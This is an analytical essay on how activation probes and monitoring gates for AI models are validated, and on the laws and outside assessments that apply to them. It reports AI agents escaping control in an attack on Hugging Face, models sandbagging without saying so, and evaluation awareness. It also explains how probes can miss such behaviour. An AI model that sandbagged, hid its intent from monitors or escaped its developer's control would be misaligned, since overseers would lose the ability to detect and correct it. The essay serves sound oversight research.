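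Deleting the cue is simpler than matching it, but the result is harder to interpret. The monitoring probe that failed when its author deleted one tag had lost the only information it could have used. *The Illusion of Intent* reports a similar drop in probes for malicious intent, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10, after the most predictive words were removed. Some of those words presumably expressed the intent. A probe with an AUROC below 0.10 also still has information, because it nearly always ranks harmless requests above malicious ones, and reversing its scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. The paper's second test, which uses harmless and malicious prompts with the same vocabulary, is more informative because the malicious prompts still express the intent.

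### Steering and removal

Surface-cue tests can show that a probe responds to the right thing in the text. They can't show that the model itself uses what the probe detects. For that, researchers alter the activations and observe the model's behaviour. Let v be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. There are two basic experiments:

- Steering adds some of the direction, h′ = h + c·v, where c sets the strength. If the behaviour appears, the direction is sufficient to produce it.
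- Removal, or ablation, takes the direction out, h′ = h − (h·v)v. If the behaviour disappears, that suggests the direction was necessary.

For the toy probe with w = (1.5, 0.5), removing its direction from h = (2, −1) leaves (0.5, −1.5). The weighted sum w·h is now zero, as it would be for any other text after the same removal, so the probe can no longer tell texts apart. The next step is to check whether the model still behaves as before.

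Both experiments need controls, usually a random direction of the same length, because any large change to a model's activations can disturb its behaviour. Steering is the weaker test of what a model normally does, since a strong enough push along a direction that only correlates with the behaviour may still produce it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention worked through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use.

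*Probing is not enough*, the unreviewed 2026 forum post with the monitoring probe, ran these experiments on a direction that earlier research had linked to refusals. Removing the direction cut the model's refusal rate from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed the rate by only two points. Adding it raised the rate to 98%, well above every control. But subtracting it changed the rate by only 18 points, not clearly more than the 17 points from an unrelated direction. So even one of the best-established directions in the field passed only some of the tests. The author had also picked the layer from five candidates using the same score that the post reports, though the candidates scored nearly alike.

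The same post cites a case much closer to a safety gate, in which Nguyen and colleagues found a direction for evaluation awareness. The direction separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of about 0.83, but steering along it recovered less than 5% of the behaviour.

Removing the monitoring probe's direction left the behaviour in place, which seemed to count against the probe. Jiang's work gives a reason to discount that result. Suppose a model stores a fact y twice, so that its activations are h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one trained on the altered activations reads y from the second copy. If the model also uses the second copy, its behaviour doesn't change, even though that behaviour depends entirely on y.

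Jiang found this in practice with small models trained on formal puzzles, such as tracking whether a string of digits has contained an odd or even number of ones. When Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe recovered its accuracy in every setting tested. Jiang then repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction until no linear probe could do better than chance or the number of removed directions reached a set limit. On the two puzzles where removing one direction had reduced the models' performance by at most 5%, removing the full set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases. Removing random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 4%.

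A single-direction test can miss information that a model depends on. Jiang argues that a large drop proves no more than a null result, since the information is still there in both cases. This seems too severe for a claim about a particular probe. If removing the probe's direction changes behaviour far more than removing comparable random directions, the model was at least sensitive to that direction, even if other copies of the information exist. Jiang worked with small models, the erasure was often incomplete in the larger of them, and linear methods can't find information stored in a nonlinear form, so the percentages may not carry over to deception in a frontier model. But refitting the probe after a removal takes little effort, and a developer who skips it can't interpret a null result.

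*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a careful removal in a much larger model. The researchers found a direction at one layer and removed it at all 80, because later layers could otherwise write it back. Responses that the paper calls derailing fell from 21 of 50 answers to 9 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but not the behaviour. The direction therefore accounted for most of the derailing, but not all of it.

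Even a successful experiment doesn't establish what the state represents. A direction that controls refusals could represent harm, an expected complaint, or a habit of answering formally. To support the label, a developer has to combine the causal test with the matched cases from the previous step and show that the direction responds to the named property when the alternatives are absent. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives a reason to check the model's behaviour after an intervention, rather than the probe's score. In its experiments on true and false statements, removing features that only the probe relied on shifted the probe's reading by 0.24, compared with 0.05 for features that the model also used.

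A gate doesn't need all this evidence if its developer makes claims only about its performance. According to *Probing is not enough*, OpenAI's June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes activation classifiers that trigger a second check, and reports that the whole system caught 94.8% of biology cases and 81.6% of cybersecurity cases. Steering experiments would add nothing to those figures, but they would become relevant if OpenAI claimed that the classifiers detect what the model intends.

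### When silence counts as evidence

When a gate relies on a claim that a model lacks some property, missed detections matter more than false alarms, which is the reverse of the usual priority. Redwood Research applies this reasoning to the alignment assessments that developers run before release, arguing that a clean result should reduce suspicion only if the assessment reliably detects misalignment. That requires that the model can't evade detection and that training hasn't made the misbehaviour harder to see without removing it.

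The threshold formula also shows how much testing this takes. Suppose an auditor plants a hidden objective in 59 independently made models and the detector finds every one. If its true detection rate were below 95%, the chance of this result would be under 5%. With a 95% detection rate and few false alarms, a clean result on a new model would lower the auditor's estimate of the chance that it has a hidden objective from 10% to about 0.6%. But nobody has made 59 such models for a probe test, and as with planted lies, the result would apply only to objectives that resemble the planted ones.

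It is hard to make the test data resemble the cases the gate has to catch. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging on models trained to underperform without mentioning it. The AUROC was 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.89 on the usual test data, where the prompt or the model's reasoning revealed the behaviour. For a probe that detects biased answers, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A developer who validated the sandbagging probe on the usual data would have had good grounds to trust its alarms on similar text, but the absence of an alarm would have been no evidence that a model wasn't sandbagging without mentioning it.

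The table sets out what each kind of claim requires. A developer needs to meet only the rows for the claims it makes.

| Claim | Required measurement | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain usable information about the property | Good ranking of new cases by a probe fixed in advance, and better ranking than position, length and similar statistics allow | Ranking at chance on new cases; if simple statistics do as well, the score is no evidence for the claim |
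| The activations improve on text | A comparison with a strong text detector that has the same information at the same moment | No gain beyond sampling error, or a gain that vanishes when the text detector also reads the reasoning |
| The gate catches a stated share of bad cases at a stated false-alarm rate | Both rates per task on new cases, with the threshold set on enough independent harmless cases | A false-alarm rate above the limit, or a detection rate below the stated share, by more than chance explains |
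| The gate will work in another product or after an update | Both rates again on the new traffic, with the old threshold | A clear change in either rate |
| The signal reflects the named property and not a surface cue | Harmless cases that share the cue, and bad cases that lack it | Alarms that follow the cue when the property is absent |
| The model uses what the probe detects | Steering and removal against random directions, with a refitted probe to check that the information is gone | Unchanged behaviour after a removal that leaves nothing for a new probe to find |
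| The model lacks the property | A high detection rate on planted cases that include models which hide the property, with an argument that they resemble natural ones | Planted cases that the detector misses, or independent evidence that the model has the property |

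## Who must supply the evidence

Outsiders can't make most of these measurements, because the developer or the host controls the activations, the real traffic and the unreleased models. People disagree about what kind of evidence a gate needs, and the answer partly determines how much evidence a developer owes outsiders.

### Internal evidence for absence claims

In a position paper from May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu argue that no behavioural test can establish that a model lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective during tests produces the same results as a model that never had one, just as Models A and B both misbehaved in 2% of tests. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence that a model has some ability or that its bias stays within a limit. For claims that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive, they also want evidence from inside the model.

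They call a safety claim "fragile assurance" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it or if its evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. Such a claim may still be true. By this definition, Anthropic's claim of a 0.05% refusal rate is fragile because outsiders can't see the traffic. The claim that Claude's activations reflect "this seems harmful" is fragile for both reasons.

Their second term, the "audit gap", compares the access that a check needs with the access outsiders can get. They rank access on five levels:

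1. sending the model prompts and reading its answers
2. reading the developer's documents as well
3. seeing activations or other internal data
4. having the full weights and training data
5. using the legal powers of a state.

If checking a claim requires access level A and outsiders have level V, the gap is the interval [V, A]. For example, if outsiders need activations to check a claim but can only send prompts, the gap is two levels.

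Seth and Sankarapu looked for this gap in 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. They gave 16 a middle rating, meaning that better access arrangements could close the gap, and three the worst rating. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, did best because it mostly deals with properties that behavioural tests can measure. (The remaining document, a United Nations resolution, got no rating.)

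This review is weaker than the argument it supports. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary texts. One of the four is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models. It allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but they say it has none. They also give it the worst rating, partly because they think it requires developers to establish that their models have no hidden objectives, which the law never mentions. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which is a duty to disclose rather than to prove. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that some regulators deliberately check a developer's process because nobody can verify the outcome.

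Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, part of a company that sells tools for explaining and monitoring AI models. They would benefit commercially if regulators asked for more evidence about models' internals, although readers can judge the argument without relying on their word.

They also concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own. Internal evidence might even create a new kind of fragile assurance, since an auditor can reproduce a probe's score exactly while the probe detects the wrong thing. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. Their answer is a voluntary pilot in which the developer supplies three kinds of evidence about the same claim:

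- a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new scenarios in which a model conceals something
- an experiment in which altering parts of the model lowers its refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations
- a comparison showing that the signal emerged during safety training and not before.

An independent body would set these minimums. A verifier would repeat the work in a sealed computing environment, within a fixed compute limit such as one day on one H100 chip, and publish the result, even a failure. If the pilot failed, regulators should ask developers to provide evidence for narrower claims.

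Publishing failures and not letting the developer set the minimums are good ideas. However, the pilot's example is a claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, which a tester can check by asking the model for that help. Claims without a testable outcome are out of scope, which seems to exclude the absence claims that motivated the paper. The AUROC minimum is based on Apollo's results for its deception probe, but a probe of the same design scored only 0.75 on lies trained into a model. If all three kinds of evidence rely on the same labelled examples, a mistake in the labels could affect all three.

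The best support for Seth and Sankarapu's position is an experiment by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, in which teams competed to find a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the model's data. This suggests that deeper access helps, but the comparison can't separate the benefit of the tools from that of the data. Seth and Sankarapu are right about the limits of behavioural tests, but they haven't shown that internal evidence can yet show that something is absent from a model.

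### Measured usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. Seth and Sankarapu trace this shift to a 2025 report that sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks and a 2025 essay by Neel Nanda and colleagues, *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. On the pragmatic view, a method is worth using if it does a useful job better than the alternatives, even if no one can fully explain why it works.

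The Gemini probes suggest that developers can test and improve a probe without a full explanation of the model's internals, which still doesn't exist for Gemini. By counting errors, Kramár and colleagues found that their early designs failed on long prompts and confirmed that the window probe fixed most of the problem. They needed to understand how the probe combined tokens, but not how Gemini represents a cyberattack.

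Counting errors requires someone to know the right answers. A security expert can supply them for cyberattack requests, but no one can yet reliably supply them for deception. A developer can build a deception probe without understanding the model, but then has to do much of the work of understanding it to validate the probe.

Suppose an auditor wants to use a probe to decide whether a whole model is deceptive. The auditor trains some models to deceive and others to be harmless, then compares their average scores with the new model's. But training also changes the length, style and language of a model's answers, which can affect the score. If harmless models trained on a narrow task average 0.3 and harmless models trained by reinforcement learning average 0.6, a new model's score of 0.5 would look suspicious compared with the first group but not the second.

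By the earlier formula, an auditor needs at least 59 independent harmless models, trained in a comparable way, to certify a false-alarm rate of 5%. The auditor also has to establish that each model is harmless. Behavioural tests might be enough, but a deceptive model could pass them. If they aren't enough, the auditor has to understand the models' internals, which the pragmatic approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

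Explanations also need validation, as a pragmatist could point out. Researchers often label a model's internal features by looking at the texts that activate them, and these explanations leave a lot out. Before relying on one, a developer would have to check that it predicts the model's behaviour, and would face most of the same problems. That doesn't make deception probes any easier to validate. Measured usefulness is a good enough standard for a gate whose mistakes people can recognise, such as one for cyberattack requests or personal information. But no one can yet measure how useful a deception gate is in the cases that matter most.

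Another way to avoid the problem is AI control, which means designing a deployment so that harm stays limited even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu object that this limits risk only while the safeguards hold, and does not show whether the model has the property a regulator asked about. For many gates, though, it is better to ask about the safeguards. A developer can show that an agent's sandbox has no route to the internet without determining whether the agent is misaligned.

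### Running a gate before the evidence is in

A developer that waits for full validation also takes a risk, because harmful requests keep arriving while it waits. An imperfect gate will stop some of them. Whether the gate does more good than harm depends on how common harmful requests are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Suppose that stopping a bad case prevents harm H and wrongly stopping a harmless one costs C. With π, d and f again standing for the share of bad cases, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, the gate does more good than harm when

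πdH > (1 − π)fC

For Goodfire's stricter Kimi K3 result, with one bad session in 1,000, H must therefore be more than about 59 times C. That is easy to meet if a bad session could help someone build a weapon, but probably too hard if a bad session means that a coding agent skipped a test. Sending flagged sessions to a second check greatly lowers C, which makes the gate easier to justify.

A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate of wrongful refusals for some groups. Anthropic's system refuses 0.05% of traffic. If biologists accounted for 1% of the traffic and received all the refusals, 5% of their requests would be refused. That example is extreme, but Anthropic's probe did flag harmless science questions more often than its language-model classifier did. Security researchers could have a similar problem with Google's probe. A developer that runs an unproven gate should therefore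 measure refusals separately for the groups most likely to be affected, and give people a way to appeal.

False reassurance is harder to count. A gate might make its developer confident enough to release a model more widely, or to cut back on human review. If it catches a share d of bad cases and use of the model grows by a factor k, then total harm changes by a factor of

k(1 − d)

A gate that catches 80% of bad cases cuts harm by 80% if use stays the same. If the developer responds by allowing ten times as much use, harm is double what it was without the gate. Apollo's deception probe design seems to catch 5% of trained lies. A probe with that catch rate would lose its whole benefit if use grew by more than 5.3%.

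The case for running an unproven gate is strong when its alarms add a check to those already in place. It is much weaker when a developer removes an existing check because the gate raised no alarm, since there may then be nothing else to stop what the gate misses.

### What the law requires

The European Union's main rules on this are in a code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the binding AI Act. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to a full risk assessment before putting one of the most advanced models on the market. They also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work, and they report to the EU's AI Office on what they have done.

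The code sets a higher standard of rigour than most published probe results meet. METR (2025), which outlines a safety framework based partly on the code, lists internal validity, external validity and reproducibility among the standards for evaluations. Roughly, these mean that a test measures what it claims to, that its result carries over to real use, and that someone else can repeat it. A deception probe has a problem with internal validity if its deceptive examples all follow an instruction to deceive, and with external validity if its threshold gives more false alarms in a new product.

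The code also covers models that behave differently in tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that minimise "model deception during model evaluation". These methods must be at least state of the art, but signatories don't have to prove that no deception took place. The code does not prefer internal evidence. It accepts alternative methods if a developer can demonstrate equal or better safety outcomes, and it invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. That principle could equally support using an unproven gate rather than none or delaying the release.

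California's SB 53 deals more directly with what companies say. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a frontier model's developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

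If a developer says publicly that its probe detects when an agent intends to escape, and the probe turns out to respond only to certain words, that could be a misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that made an honest mistake after a sensible test probably wouldn't violate it. Repeating the claim after a failed test would be much harder to defend.

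Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and they apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on misleading statements but aren't named in the penalty clause. A company such as Goodfire that only makes probes for other companies' models wouldn't be covered at all.

The ban may also encourage companies to say less, since they can't mislead anyone with a claim they never make. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk and to summarise the results for each new frontier model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but SB 53 doesn't require independent audits. An earlier version would have required them from 2030, but lawmakers removed that provision, according to a California Legislature analysis.

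Federal advertising law covers more companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them. In 2025 it applied this rule to Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and that its underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing. The resulting order bars Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

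If a company advertises that its probe catches 94% of bad sessions, it needs evidence for the kind of sessions its customers will reasonably expect the figure to cover. Distribution shift is therefore a consumer protection issue. The evidence the FTC would want for "detects intent" is less clear, because customers could take the phrase as a claim about either the model's internal state or the probe's performance.

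California is now also using general consumer law in a case about monitoring. It sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face, citing the state's consumer protection law and public nuisance, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the Attorney General's claim that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight during experimental tests while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has tested these allegations.

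In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true of the misbehaviour, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the assurances. A developer has to show that its monitors were on before it can support a promise of constant oversight, and OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running on the July tests.

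Industry guidance adds recommendations to these duties. In 2026, the safety research organisation FAR.AI published a minimal standard that recommends internal monitors, and OpenAI issued guidelines for safety cases that September. Recommending a monitor is useful but doesn't specify how many bad cases it has to catch. A safety case can fill this gap only if it includes the figures and an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable, which the reviewers of DeepMind's case for Gemini found missing.

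### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI accepts that its own word isn't enough. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. The difficulty has been agreeing on what assessors may see and publish.

METR (2026) could read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought when it evaluated the model in June, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) likewise approved what non-public information about them METR could disclose.

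METR and Redwood Research had more access to OpenAI in July and August, when each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it redacted. The evaluators also hadn't verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards.

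In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the organisations will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, gives more detail on the terms.

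| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | OpenAI can withhold some information and selects the staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Covers one run; the scope of a broader test of the monitors is not yet agreed |
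| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Not given | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's task is the closest to the claims of absence that worry Seth and Sankarapu. It will assess the claims that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developer, that strong tests fail to bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. To test the last claim, Apollo could plant cases of subversion and count how many the monitors find. That count would be more informative than a record of no detected attempts, especially now that Astra's reasoning reveals less.

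Apollo's rules on publication also improve on the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

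Goodfire comes closest to supplying the internal evidence Seth and Sankarapu want, but the main readers of its findings will be the people whose work it examines. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Even so, outsiders would have more reason to trust its findings if someone without a commercial relationship with OpenAI could reproduce them.

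Critics say none of this amounts to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, who co-wrote the 2025 warning about written reasoning and later left OpenAI, says he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more.

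Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI's control over the assessment's staff and scope. It also points out that outsiders had little time in the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

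OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. AI companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. These are good reasons for confidentiality agreements and supervised devices, but weaker reasons for letting OpenAI choose which employees an assessor may question.

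How much the restrictions matter depends on the claim being assessed. An assessor measuring how often a monitor catches planted misbehaviour needs the monitor, realistic cases and the logs, but probably not access to Slack. Staff's messages to each other do matter for finding out whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and the assessor must also be able to talk freely to staff. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows those rules. Yet an assessor could have learned about July's missing monitors more easily from an employee than from a probe.

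A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer because it is due to include information on how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. Barrett and colleagues could not get a clear answer on this point for Gemini 2.5.
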